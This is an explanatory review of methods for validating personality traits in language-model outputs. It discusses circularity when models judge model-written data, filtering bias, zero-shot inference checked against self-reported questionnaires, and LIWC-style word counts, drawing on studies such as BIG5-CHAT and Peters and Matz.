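2. GPT-3.5 acted as a screenwriter and turned each sentence into a dialogue between a questioner and a replier who was meant to show the trait.
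3. GPT-3.5 judged the replier's personality from the dialogue, and the researchers discarded dialogues that didn't match the label.

This left 10,424 dialogues, about a thousand for each pole of each trait. Dan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on them and had it answer a Big Five questionnaire in its own words. GPT-3.5 then converted the answers into points. The trained model did better than the alternatives, which included GPT-4 given a detailed personality description. But GPT-3.5 was scoring a model trained on its own output, so preference leakage may have contributed.

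The students' self-reports come from outside the loop, but the first step loses most of the information in them. Each label describes the student who wrote the whole essay, while GPT-3.5 keeps only the sentences it classifies as showing the trait. If a conscientious student writes mostly about football, GPT-3.5 will probably discard those sentences. It takes only a topic from the sentences it keeps, and writes the dialogue itself.

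### What filtering does to the texts

After the third step, GPT-3.5's judgement matches the label of every remaining dialogue, because the researchers removed the ones where it didn't. Agreement would also have been perfect if they had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, because they would have removed the half or so that didn't match. The share of texts that a judge rejects is more informative, although a low share might only mean that GPT-3.5 can identify the traits in dialogues it wrote itself.

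Filtering can also make a dataset more stereotyped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 texts meant to show a trait. The display is blatant in 400 and subtle in 600. The judge accepts 95% of the blatant texts and 40% of the subtle ones:

| | Written | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant texts | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Subtle texts | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| Blatant share | 40% | 61% | 5% |

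The size of the shift depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

odds of blatant after = odds of blatant before × (0.95 / 0.40)

A judge that accepted 90% of the subtle texts would raise the blatant share only to 41%.

Some of the 360 subtle texts may not express the trait at all, and the judge would be right to reject those. But a rejection doesn't show whether the trait is missing or just subtle, so people would have to read a sample of the rejected texts to find out.

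The length of the surviving dialogues suggests that stereotypes got into Dan and colleagues' dataset. The table shows the dialogues' average words per turn next to the average tokens per reply in BIG5-CHAT, a dataset based partly on human writing. The units differ, so only the gaps between high and low are comparable.

| Trait | P-Tailor, high pole | P-Tailor, low pole | BIG5-CHAT, high pole | BIG5-CHAT, low pole |
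|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 26.6 | 15.4 | 57.2 | 51.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 26.2 | 12.5 | 56.4 | 57.3 |
| Extraversion | 40.2 | 12.5 | 57.3 | 51.0 |
| Agreeableness | 28.5 | 11.5 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| Neuroticism | 19.2 | 12.2 | 57.7 | 55.6 |

In P-Tailor's dialogues, the extraverts use more than three times as many words as the introverts, and characters at the low end of every other trait are terse too. Nothing in the research on human writing suggests that careless, unkind and calm people all write short replies. GPT-3.5 may have portrayed people who score low on a trait as having little to say.

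### BIG5-CHAT: starting from human posts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, wanted training data that reflected how people with a trait really write. They began with 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's Big Five scores. For each trait, they trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on posts by authors who scored in the top and bottom thirds for that trait. The model learned to continue a post from its first five words in the style of either group.

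The small models' posts were often monotonous or incoherent, so Li and colleagues used them to steer a larger model, Llama-3-70B. Both are now outdated. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The researchers combined the two models' logits at each step:

combined logit = larger model's logit + 0.5 × small model's logit

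In this way they produced 100,000 replies to 10,000 everyday scenarios taken from dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Each scenario has ten replies, one for each pole of each trait.

Human writing therefore influences the choice of words, but so do two language models. One of the small model's own posts reads "rusted root at the lilac festival", which doesn't obviously express any trait. In a sample reply from the finished dataset, a highly open speaker thanks a friend for ending a creative rut, mentions an art project and calls the friend a muse. These are only two examples, but they suggest that much of the obvious display of openness came from what Llama already associated with the trait.

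Li and colleagues checked the small models with a classifier trained on the same Facebook posts and their writers' personality scores. It detected the intended level of the trait in 80.4% of the small models' posts, compared with 59.2% of the posts GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same five opening words. Because the classifier was trained on those scores, this is a better check than having GPT-3.5 grade itself. However, the small models were trained on the same data, so they and the classifier would share any quirks in it.

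The classifier was right about 93.8% of new posts from the collection, which is a reason to suspect such quirks. Word categories explain about 5% of the variance in self-reported traits, enough to tell the top third from the bottom third only about 60% of the time. A good classifier uses more than word categories, but the gap between 60% and 93.8% is very large for short posts. It would be easier to explain if the same authors appeared in both the training and test posts, or if a program had estimated the scores from the authors' wording. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on student essays with self-reported traits, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%. They conclude that the essays are unsuitable for this kind of classifier, but the result would also make sense if human writing contains only weak evidence of traits.

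They also compared word use in the finished dataset with earlier findings. Highly open speakers used a larger vocabulary and extraverts wrote more, as they expected from research on people. The replies by extraverts were about 0.75 standard deviations longer than those by introverts. We can compare this with what the correlations in the Koutsoumpis meta-analysis imply for the top and bottom thirds of a population:

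| Evidence about extraversion and length | Correlation | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports, writing | 0.03 | 0.07 SD |
| Self-reports, speech | 0.23 | 0.50 SD |
| Observer reports | 0.31 | 0.68 SD |

The dataset is closest to the observers' impressions of extraverts. Because it consists of dialogue, speech may be a fairer comparison than writing, and compared with speech the exaggeration is modest. But checking only whether extraverts write more can't show whether the difference is realistic or stereotyped.

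Two graduate students compared 200 BIG5-CHAT replies with replies from a prompted Llama-3-70B. They judged the BIG5-CHAT replies more expressive of the trait in 50% of cases and less expressive in 10%, and the figures for realism were similar. The human posts therefore seem to have improved the dataset, at least in these readers' judgment.

### Life stories from real questionnaire scores

The life-stories study by Wigler and colleagues takes its outside information from real people's questionnaire scores. A model recovered these scores from the stories with an average correlation of 0.75. The questionnaire, HEXACO-60, measures honesty-humility and five traits similar to the Big Five. The analysis included a story for every participant, so the result does not depend on keeping only the successful ones.

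Wigler and colleagues also checked for leakage, meaning that the judge might recover the scores from copied questionnaire items or biographical details. In about 2.3 million words, no sentence came close to reproducing an item. They also removed the biographical details from the descriptions and had models match each story to one of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose correctly 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 95% of the time, probably because it had also edited the descriptions, as they point out.

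Circularity remains between writing the stories and reading them. One model is given a high score for emotionality and writes a story full of vulnerability, and another model reads the story and infers a high score. This works if both models associate emotionality with vulnerability, whether or not the participant ever talks that way. GPT-5.4, a judge from another developer, recovered the scores from the same stories almost as well (0.74).

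The stories reflect personality traits much more clearly than the participants' real conversations do. Depending on the trait, scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.83 with estimates from the stories, but at only 0.05 to 0.42 with estimates from the conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a story has about 8,000 words and a conversation lasted three minutes. The stories were also unusually uniform. Relative to the average, sentence length varied about 14 times as much between people in the conversations as between stories.

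Models rated ten features in both the stories and the conversations, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, from 0.08 for humour to 0.27 for vulnerability. Wigler and colleagues describe nine of the ten correlations as significant, but only five meet the stricter threshold they set to allow for ten tests, and warmth is not one of them. Stories for people with high emotionality scores varied more in mood from section to section (0.30), and those people's real conversations also varied more in mood from one partner to the next (0.17). This pattern is hard to dismiss as a simple stereotype, but language models rated the mood in both cases, so human ratings would make the finding more convincing.

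### Training on the results

A model trained on filtered texts learns from the mixture that the judge accepted. In the invented example, a model that reproduced this mixture would write blatant texts 61% of the time. If researchers then filtered its texts with the same judge and trained another model on them, the share would rise to 79%, and after a third round to 90%. Real models won't reproduce the mixture exactly, but no step in this process restores the subtle texts that the judge rejected.

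Training can produce extreme scores even without a filter. After Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on BIG5-CHAT, it scored 5.0 out of 5 on each Big Five Inventory trait when told to be high on that trait, and averaged 1.3 when told to be low. Authors in the top third of a trait are unlikely to average 5.0, so the model went well beyond the people it was meant to resemble. Showing the untrained model ten examples from the dataset gave more moderate averages of 4.1 and 2.2. Li and colleagues treat the more extreme scores as better, but they also found that the correlations between traits were closer to those seen in people for the trained model than for the prompted one.

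A judge trained to recognise extraversion from P-Tailor's dialogues could do well by counting words, and would then rate any long reply as extraverted. Testing it on other dialogues from the dataset wouldn't reveal the problem, since GPT-3.5 wrote those too.

Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, avoided this by testing on a different kind of text. Their system plays a difficult patient so medical staff can practise calming people down. It needs a judge that scores each message for dominance and warmth, two dimensions from research on how people deal with one another. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,210 German sentences to train the judge, first describing each of 11 levels of a dimension and then writing sentences to match. The researchers noticed that these sentences tended to show a trait clearly, whereas real conversations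 are full of messages like "Okay" and "No".

They therefore tested their judges on 109 more realistic messages from patients and doctors, which three experts with a background in psychology had rated. They trained a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, in two ways, once with a small add-on and once by replacing only its final layer. The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the experts' median rating and how far off it was on average. For the untrained models, it shows results from the better of two prompts.

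| Judge | Dominance: exact | Dominance: average miss | Warmth: exact | Warmth: average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 2% | 3.0 | 4% | 4.0 |
| Qwen, add-on | 26% | 1.6 | 7% | 2.8 |
| Qwen, new final layer | 23% | 2.2 | 16% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 2.8 | 32% | 1.1 |

Training on GPT-4.1's sentences clearly helped the small models, so machine-written data can be useful despite its exaggerations. The small models did better than GPT-4.1 on dominance, perhaps because GPT-4.1 portrays dominance recognisably but uses the rating scale differently from the experts. On warmth, both small models did much worse than GPT-4.1. The researchers needed the experts' ratings to discover that the same training method worked much better for dominance than for warmth.

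As in the PERSONA check, the experts rated only how the texts came across. Some circularity also returned when 40 people tried the system, because GPT-4.1 played the patient and GPT-4.1 mini, from the same family, scored the users' messages. Pielage and colleagues report that the patient became warmer as users did. But their analysis measured the patient's warmth by a setting that the program adjusts towards the user's score, so the result mainly confirms that the program follows its rules.

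## Testing judges on human writing with self-reported traits

Researchers can break this circle by having judges score texts written by people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire. Because people wrote the texts, the judge can't be recognising another model's idea of an extravert. The trait scores come from the writers' own answers, not from another reader's ratings. A judge that relies on stereotypes will match the questionnaires only as far as the stereotypes are true of these writers. The correlation between a judge's scores and the self-reports is therefore a rough measure of how well the judge detects the ways traits actually show in writing, which agreement between judges can't provide.

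### Streams of thought and video diaries

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They studied more than 160 people in two samples. People in one sample recorded whatever was passing through their minds, and those in the other kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models then read what each person had said and answered personality questions as that person would. The scoring was zero-shot, meaning the models had instructions but no examples or training for the task.

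The models' scores agreed with the self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established measures do, including ratings by people who know the person, repeated questionnaires during daily life, and machine-learning models built to predict traits from text. Agreement varied among the seven models, and the average of their scores agreed best with the self-reports.

According to *Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, the scores predicted not only trait questionnaire results but also outcomes such as stress, social behaviour, mental-health diagnoses and whether people had sought treatment. A judge that recognised only empty stereotypes couldn't make these predictions. But people who are under stress or seeing a therapist may well say so in a diary, and a judge could predict treatment from such a remark without learning anything else about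 the person's neuroticism.

The press release suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do, but it also says the study did not test this. The benchmark for friends and family presumably comes from earlier research on different people. The samples were also small, each with fewer than 160 people. Even with 160, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.52.

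### Interviews, essays and posts

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, got much weaker results. Of 555 interviews with American adults about their daily lives and recent good and bad experiences, 518 were usable. The transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words. In the same session, the participants completed the BFI-10, a version of the Big Five Inventory with only two items per trait. Four models, including GPT-5-Mini and GPT-4.1-Mini, then estimated each person's traits.

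The highest correlation with any self-reported trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1-Mini's estimates of conscientiousness. Its correlations for the other four traits were between 0.02 and 0.13. The models also predicted answers to individual items. For the item "is outgoing, sociable", every model's predictions correlated negatively with the participants' answers.

These figures could mean that the judges misread the interviews, or that the interviews contain little evidence of the traits. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, trained several smaller models on the same interviews and questionnaire scores. The best result was 0.255, for openness. Even these trained models could predict very little, which suggests that the judges were not the only problem. But about 500 people is a small training set for this purpose.

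The way the transcripts were prepared may have made the task harder. Zhu, Li and colleagues describe removing common function words with a standard tool, whose list includes "I" and "not". If the judges read the transcripts in that form, "I am not nervous" would have become "nervous".

Di Cursi and colleagues gave models the simpler task of deciding whether a trait is present or absent in a text. They tested GPT-4 and four small open models, all now outdated, on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts by people with known questionnaire scores. Only 13 of 135 experiments reached an F1 of at least 0.5 for both "present" and "absent". An F1 of 0.5 is about what coin tosses would score if half the writers had the trait.

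Yes-or-no tests can look worse than they are, because weak correlations don't classify people well. If a judge's scores correlate with a trait at r, both are normally distributed, and we split both at the median, the share of people the judge puts in the correct half is

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.3, this gives 60%. Di Cursi and colleagues take 60% as representative of the best systems before language models, so those systems did about as well as a judge with a correlation of 0.3.

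The test was also harsh. The median Reddit post had only 25 words, and the simpler of the two prompts told the open models to evaluate the content of the text rather than the person, because many models refuse to assess people. The models therefore rated the traits displayed in the text, but the researchers scored those ratings against the writers' self-reports.

Part of the weakness may come from zero-shot scoring. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared several ways of scoring people's written answers. Zero-shot scoring performed worst and models trained for the task performed best, although every method showed some validity. Models trained to predict direct evaluations of the answers achieved an average correlation of 0.83. These evaluations are easier to predict than self-reports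 because evaluators see only the text.

Zero-shot scoring is not worse in every comparison. In *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews*, scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on responses from 685 people were about as valid as those from a model built for the task, or more valid.

An early study of the same two models found correlations between these extremes. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave the models 200 Facebook posts by each of 1,000 people who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models' ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at an average of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, compared with 0.37 for an earlier model trained on Facebook text.

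Newer models have not clearly improved on this. Marengo and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Their highest correlation with self-report was 0.31, even after they combined both models' scores across several periods. Both models have since been replaced, and the study used a much shorter questionnaire.

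### Why the results differ

| Study | Text | Questionnaire | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (GPT-4.1-Mini) | One interview | 10 items | 0.02 to 0.25 |
| Marengo and Settanni | Two years of Facebook posts | 10 items | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook posts | 100 items | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* | 20 guided chats | 50 items | 0.38 to 0.58 |

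The highest figures come from conversations designed to bring out the traits. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked people four questions about each trait, such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The study had only 33 participants, so its figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the lowest runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, a 2024 study by Peters and others had 600 Americans chat with GPT-4. The average correlation with self-report was about 0.45 when the chat was designed to assess personality, and lowest when the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant. Chawota and colleagues also found that questions written for a particular trait worked better than generic ones, because the answers contained more information about the trait.

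The interviews have a different problem, because people talked about recent events. One participant described a week full of recruitment events and meetings with friends. The model gave them 4.5 out of 5 for extraversion, but their self-report score was 2.0. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that the model mistook an unusually social week for a lasting tendency.

This should be less of a problem with diaries kept over many days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting trait accounts for 20% of the variation in how extraverted people sound on a single day. Even a perfect reading of one day's text would correlate with the trait at only √0.20, or 0.45. Averaging 14 days would reduce the day-to-day variation to a fourteenth and raise the correlation to 0.88. This may help explain why Wright and colleagues did better with diaries than the interview studies did with much longer transcripts.

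Longer texts make judges more accurate, but only up to a point. When a judge saw only the first 100 words of an interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words they rose to as much as 0.22, but the full transcripts brought no clear improvement. Peters and Matz likewise found that a judge reached much of its accuracy with the first 20 posts.

Short questionnaires lower the correlations too, because their scores contain more random error. By the standard correction for unreliability, a correlation of 0.35 with an error-free questionnaire would fall to 0.25 on a two-item questionnaire with a reliability of 0.5, and to 0.33 on a twenty-item questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9. This could explain the difference between the best interview result and a typical Facebook result, but not why GPT-4.1-Mini's correlation for extraversion was only 0.04 in the interviews, since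 Marengo and Settanni got 0.27 for that trait with an equally short questionnaire.

Combining scores can help, depending on which scores researchers combine. In the interview study, GPT-4.1-Mini gave nearly the same trait scores each time it read a transcript (reliabilities from 0.81 to 1.00), so averaging more runs of the same model would have added little. Averaging over different models can cancel one model's quirks, and averaging over different periods can cancel the effects of an unusual week.

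The form of the question may also matter. Zhu and Coifman (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini estimated traits more accurately when they first predicted the person's answers to the ten items. Wright and colleagues also had their models answer personality questions. In the larger interview study, however, predictions of individual items were as weak as the direct trait scores.

A judge could also flag texts that contain too little evidence. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, had GPT-4 rate its confidence in some of its estimates. These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, so researchers couldn't use them to exclude uninformative texts.

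### Judges agree with each other more than with the writer

Marengo and Settanni's study reports both the agreement between two judges and their accuracy. When the researchers combined each model's scores across several periods, the agreement between Gemini and GPT-4o ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. Even when they also combined the two models' scores, the results correlated with self-report at only 0.18 for neuroticism and 0.27 for extraversion.

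Poor self-reports are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Suppose that the judges agreed about extraversion only because both were detecting the writers' real extraversion. Each judge would then correlate with the real trait at √0.83, or 0.91. If the errors in the self-reports were unrelated to the judges' scores, the correlation between self-reports and the real trait would be

0.27 / 0.91 = 0.30

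The same calculation gives 0.24 for neuroticism. Even a ten-item questionnaire should correlate with the real trait more strongly than that. If the self-reports correlated with real extraversion at 0.7, the judges would correlate with it at about 0.39. The trait would then account for 0.39², or 0.15, of the 0.83 agreement, and the other 0.68 would have to come from something else the judges share.

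The circularity argument predicts this pattern, but something other than a shared stereotype could also cause it. The judges read the same posts, and some people may consistently present themselves on Facebook as more outgoing than they are elsewhere. The combined scores were fairly stable, with correlations over two years ranging from 0.44 for conscientiousness to 0.60 for openness. The judges could therefore be detecting a real and lasting online manner that a questionnaire about life in general doesn't capture, and be wrong only about how these people behave elsewhere.

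The interview study shows more directly that agreement between judges can change greatly while accuracy barely changes. Agreement between GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama and DeepSeek on the traits ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, on a measure that also falls when one judge gives higher scores than another. When the researchers prompted the models to identify relevant cues and reason about them before scoring, agreement fell to between 0.11 and 0.34. But GPT-4.1-Mini's correlation with self-reported conscientiousness only moved from 0.25 to 0.24, and its other correlations remained low. Choosing the prompt with the higher agreement would therefore have hardly improved accuracy.

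A result from Peters and Matz suggests that judges may respond to something besides the trait. In the self-reports, women were about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men, but in GPT-4's scores the difference was about 0.9. Women's self-reported neuroticism was also about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men's, but GPT-4's scores showed no significant difference. One plausible explanation is that women's posts contained more of the friendly language that GPT-4 associates with agreeableness. However, the correlations within each gender were similar to the overall ones, so gender differences were not the main source of GPT-4's accuracy.

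### How independent a self-report is

Self-reports and a judge's ratings are both imperfect measures of personality, but they can still check each other if their errors have different causes. A judge's stereotype of extraverts doesn't influence which boxes a writer ticked months earlier, so even a correlation of 0.3 is evidence that the text contains information about the writer's self-image. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* is therefore too pessimistic when it describes this kind of validation as "inherently circular" on the grounds that nobody can observe personality directly and the questionnaire has biases of its own.

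A person's self-image is harder to rule out as a shared cause of error in the questionnaire and the judge's rating. People who wrongly believe they are disorganised may complain about it in a diary and tick "disagree" next to "does a thorough job". A judge that rates them as disorganised because of the complaint will agree with the questionnaire, and both will be wrong about how they work.

The risk is greatest when people describe themselves in trait words. In *Personality in just a few words* (Sikström, Valavičiūtė and Kajonius, 2025), some participants described their own personality in five words. Someone who writes "shy" has practically answered an extraversion item. A judge can produce a matching score from the ordinary meaning of the word alone, and language models are very good at matching questionnaire items to traits.

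Questions that improve agreement with self-report can therefore make the test less independent. A person who tells a chatbot that she would rather be alone than call a friend has given evidence of introversion, but she has also nearly answered a questionnaire item. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, all participants chatted before filling in the questionnaire, so the conversations may also have influenced their answers. A fairer test of a judge would use text in which people do not describe their own personality.

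Friends' ratings should help to detect errors in how people see themselves. Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of their users. On average, the friends' ratings correlated with GPT-4's scores (0.28) nearly as highly as with the self-reports (0.30). So GPT-4's scores didn't merely reflect what users believed about themselves. But the friends had probably seen many of the same posts. For conscientiousness, the models' scores and the friends' ratings were closer to each other than either was to the self-reports. Peters and Matz suggest that the models and the friends relied on similar cues, which may not match how users see themselves.

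The test texts may also have been in the judge's training data. The student essays that Di Cursi and colleagues used date from 1999 and are available online with the writers' trait labels. A model that had memorised the labels would seem to infer personality from the writing. The models in that study did poorly on these essays, which suggests that memorisation didn't help them much, but newer models may have memorised more. The 555 interviews are less likely to have this problem, because the researchers have not released them publicly.

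### From human writing to generated text

Even within human writing, a judge's accuracy on one kind of text is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Peters and Matz, and separately Marengo and Settanni, found that models underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness from Facebook posts. On the interviews, models overestimated the same two traits, and nearly 300 more people got high scores from the models than from their self-reports. A correction based on the Facebook posts would have raised interview scores that were already too high.

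Generated text differs even more. The people in the diaries and interviews talked about their lives, so a judge could consider what they had done as well as how they sounded. A chatbot's reply about a lost parcel doesn't describe personal behaviour, such as going to parties or missing deadlines, so the judge lacks much of the evidence that makes it useful on human writing.

Models also write differently from people when they continue a human text. Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, gave two small models the first half of stream-of-consciousness essays and sometimes specified the writer's Big Five characteristics. The models' texts consistently had little in common with the human ones.

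A model told to be extraverted displays the trait because of the instruction. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.3 with diary writers' self-reported traits might detect that instruction almost every time. That would not make its scores a good guide to how the model usually behaves.

A judge that fails on human writing may still be useful for measuring how a generated text comes across, because a reader may recognise an obvious display of warmth without being able to tell from their writing which of two strangers is kinder.

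## Word counts and other text statistics as a check

To apply evidence from human writing to generated text, researchers can find which words people with a trait such as extraversion use more often, then count those words in a model's replies. The counts don't depend on a grading model's concept of extraversion, which the target model might share.

### Counting words in fixed categories

In closed-vocabulary analysis, researchers fix the word lists before they look at the texts. The usual program is LIWC, whose current version has over 100 such lists. Its list for affiliation, for example, has more than 350 entries, including "community" and "together", according to LIWC's *How It Works*. For most categories the score is a percentage:

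score = 100 × words in the category / all words in the text

Two invented examples are "I am so happy and grateful that you came to the party" and "I was not happy when I heard about my exam".

| Text | Words | Positive emotion | "I" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party sentence | 12 | 2 (16.7%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Exam sentence | 10 | 1 (10.0%) | 3 (30.0%) |
| Both together | 22 | 3 (13.6%) | 4 (18.2%) |

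The exam sentence scores 10% for positive emotion although its writer is unhappy, because the program counts "happy" and ignores "not". Such errors matter less in long texts, but some don't average out. For example, a report on crude oil uses "crude" neutrally, even though the word may be negative in student essays. According to LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, a few very common words also tend to supply most of a category's score, so checking which words produced a result is useful.

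### Learning the words from people

Open-vocabulary analysis starts without word lists. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) introduced it to personality research on a large scale, using 15.4 million Facebook messages by about 75,000 volunteers. Each volunteer had written at least 1,000 words, and nearly all had completed a Big Five questionnaire.

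The researchers extracted single words, phrases of two or three words, and topics. A topic is a group of words that tend to occur in the same messages, such as the days of the week. An algorithm finds the topics without any information about personality. A person's use of a topic is

use of topic = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person)

where p(word | person) is the word's share of everything the person wrote, and p(topic | word) is the probability that the word belongs to the topic. Schwartz and colleagues then tested each word, phrase and topic separately for a relationship with each trait, controlling for age and gender. With about 20,000 tests, some relationships will appear by chance, so they divided the significance threshold of 0.001 by the number of tests.

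Predictably, extraverts wrote "party" more often and introverts wrote "computer" more often. Introverts also mentioned Japanese comics and cartoons more, and emotionally stable people mentioned basketball, church and meetings more, neither of which was predictable. A researcher listing words for emotional stability in advance would probably not have included "meetings".

Schwartz and colleagues tested how much information the words contained by fitting a model to data from three quarters of the volunteers and predicting the traits of the rest. They measured the accuracy of the predictions with R, the square root of the share of variance explained, which can be read much like a correlation.

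| Trait | R, LIWC categories | R, words, phrases and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Adding the LIWC categories to the learned features did not improve the predictions, so the learned features already contained everything useful in the LIWC categories, at least on Facebook.

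Later reviews found correlations of a similar size. *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 estimates and found average correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 for the five traits. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) reviewed 220 papers that predicted personality from various digital records, and put the credible upper limits between 0.42 and 0.48. Only a fifth of the papers reported using separate data for training, tuning and testing, so there is good reason to doubt higher figures.

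Learning weights for single words requires data from many people. When Schwartz and colleagues repeated their analysis of gender, which is much easier to detect than personality, with 50 volunteers, they found no significant words or phrases. With 500 they found seven, and with 50,000 they found 13,152. A small laboratory is therefore better off using LIWC or published weights.

### How independent the counts are

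A word count is independent of a judge in two ways. Its rule is fixed and open to inspection, so anyone can list the words behind a score and reproduce it. The link between a word and a trait can also come from comparing people's writing with their own questionnaire answers, rather than from a reader's impression.

Word counts can contradict a stereotype. Boyd and Pennebaker's *Language-based Personality* gives the example of narcissists, whom many people expect to talk about themselves more than others do. Carey and colleagues measured how often narcissists say "I" and found that this expectation was wrong. A judge that had learned the popular belief could not detect the mistake from the text alone.

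This independence is limited because people decided which words belong in LIWC's categories, and researchers decide which categories to examine. Someone who checks extraversion only by counting party words is still testing for the stereotype. Weights learned from questionnaires avoid this problem but carry over the questionnaires' errors, which is why Boyd and Pennebaker object to treating self-reports as the true scores.

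Some text statistics are closer to a judge than to a count. Moreno and colleagues describe a study in which Kwantes and colleagues turned essays and traits into vectors, lists of numbers learned from which words occur in similar contexts, and measured how similar each essay's vector was to a trait's. This method uses no chat model, but it still scores a text by how close its meaning is to the trait.

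Generated text can also imitate the markers of a trait, since a model told to be warm will readily write "happy" and "love". A difference in word counts in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence that the model validly expresses the trait. The size of the difference is more informative.

### Three measures of the same conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han and colleagues applied three measures to the same agents. Each agent was prompted to show a high or low level of one trait and talked to a partner with no personality prompt.

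- LIWC counted words in categories that the Koutsoumpis meta-analysis had linked to the trait.
- A trained classifier labelled each utterance as showing the trait or not. It combined word-based features with BERT, an early language model, and had no information about the situation.
- A model judge rated the agent from 1 to 5 on every trait, and its prompt described the situation.

All three mostly separated the high from the low agents in the intended direction, but they differed in which tasks showed the separation clearly. The classifier distinguished the agents best in small talk and less well in the refund dispute and the decision about which artworks to save. The judge was also weaker in the dispute, but it distinguished the agents well in the artworks task. Most of the LIWC differences were as constant across tasks as those for positive emotion words. One exception was the sentence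 length of extraverted agents, which fell from 17.6 words in small talk to 15.5 in the dispute.

The most interesting disagreement between the judge and the classifier is on the artworks task. The judge's scores may reflect conduct that the classifier missed, such as an agent giving way on its ranking. But the judge's prompt also repeated much of the agents' instructions, which gave it an advantage. It defined the top score for conscientiousness as "disciplined, reliable, efficient" and the bottom one as "careless", and all four words appear in the prompts that created the agents. The classifier had no such prompt, but it may have been applied to a kind of text it was not trained on. Novikov and colleagues found that text-based models perform substantially worse outside their training domain, though still better than chance.

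Han and colleagues interpret the changes between settings as adaptation to context, similar to what people do, but the word counts barely support this interpretation. The researchers attribute the lack of variation in the counts to LIWC's use of different categories for different traits. That makes it hard to compare extraversion with agreeableness, but it doesn't explain why the same category stays constant for the same trait in four very different conversations.

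In small talk, "I" words made up 5.2% of the words used by agents labelled high in neuroticism and 9.2% of those used by agents labelled low. The high agents also used fewer negative emotion words. Han and colleagues list both differences as agreeing with earlier research, but people who describe themselves as neurotic say "I" slightly more often. The meta-analysis reports correlations for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so the labels may be reversed. In that case, the agents behaved as expected. Otherwise, counting words revealed that the agents wrote contrary to their prompts.

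### Which markers survive a rewrite

A comparison with human writing needs reliable markers, and rewriting by a model can remove some of them. In *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini Pro, all now outdated, rewrote 2,348 essays by students who had completed the Big Five Inventory. One prompt told the models to rephrase the text, and the other told them to improve its grammar and syntax. The table shows how some markers correlated with the students' traits before and after rewriting, for each of the six combinations of model and prompt.

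| Marker and trait | Original essays | Range over six rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion words and neuroticism | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| "I" words and neuroticism | 0.15 | −0.02 to 0.16 |
| Positive emotion words and extraversion | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Anger words and conscientiousness | −0.12 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| Swear words and agreeableness | −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Long words and openness | 0.09 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

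Negative emotion words still marked neuroticism after every rewrite. A student who complains about an exam still complains in the polished version. Long words no longer reliably marked openness, perhaps because the models made everyone's vocabulary more formal. "I" words remained a marker after every rewrite except Gemini's rephrasing.

Some of the losses are small. Sourati and colleagues report that the link between anger words and neuroticism disappeared in every rewrite, but the correlation only went from 0.07 to between 0.05 and 0.07, which moved it from just above the significance threshold to just below it.

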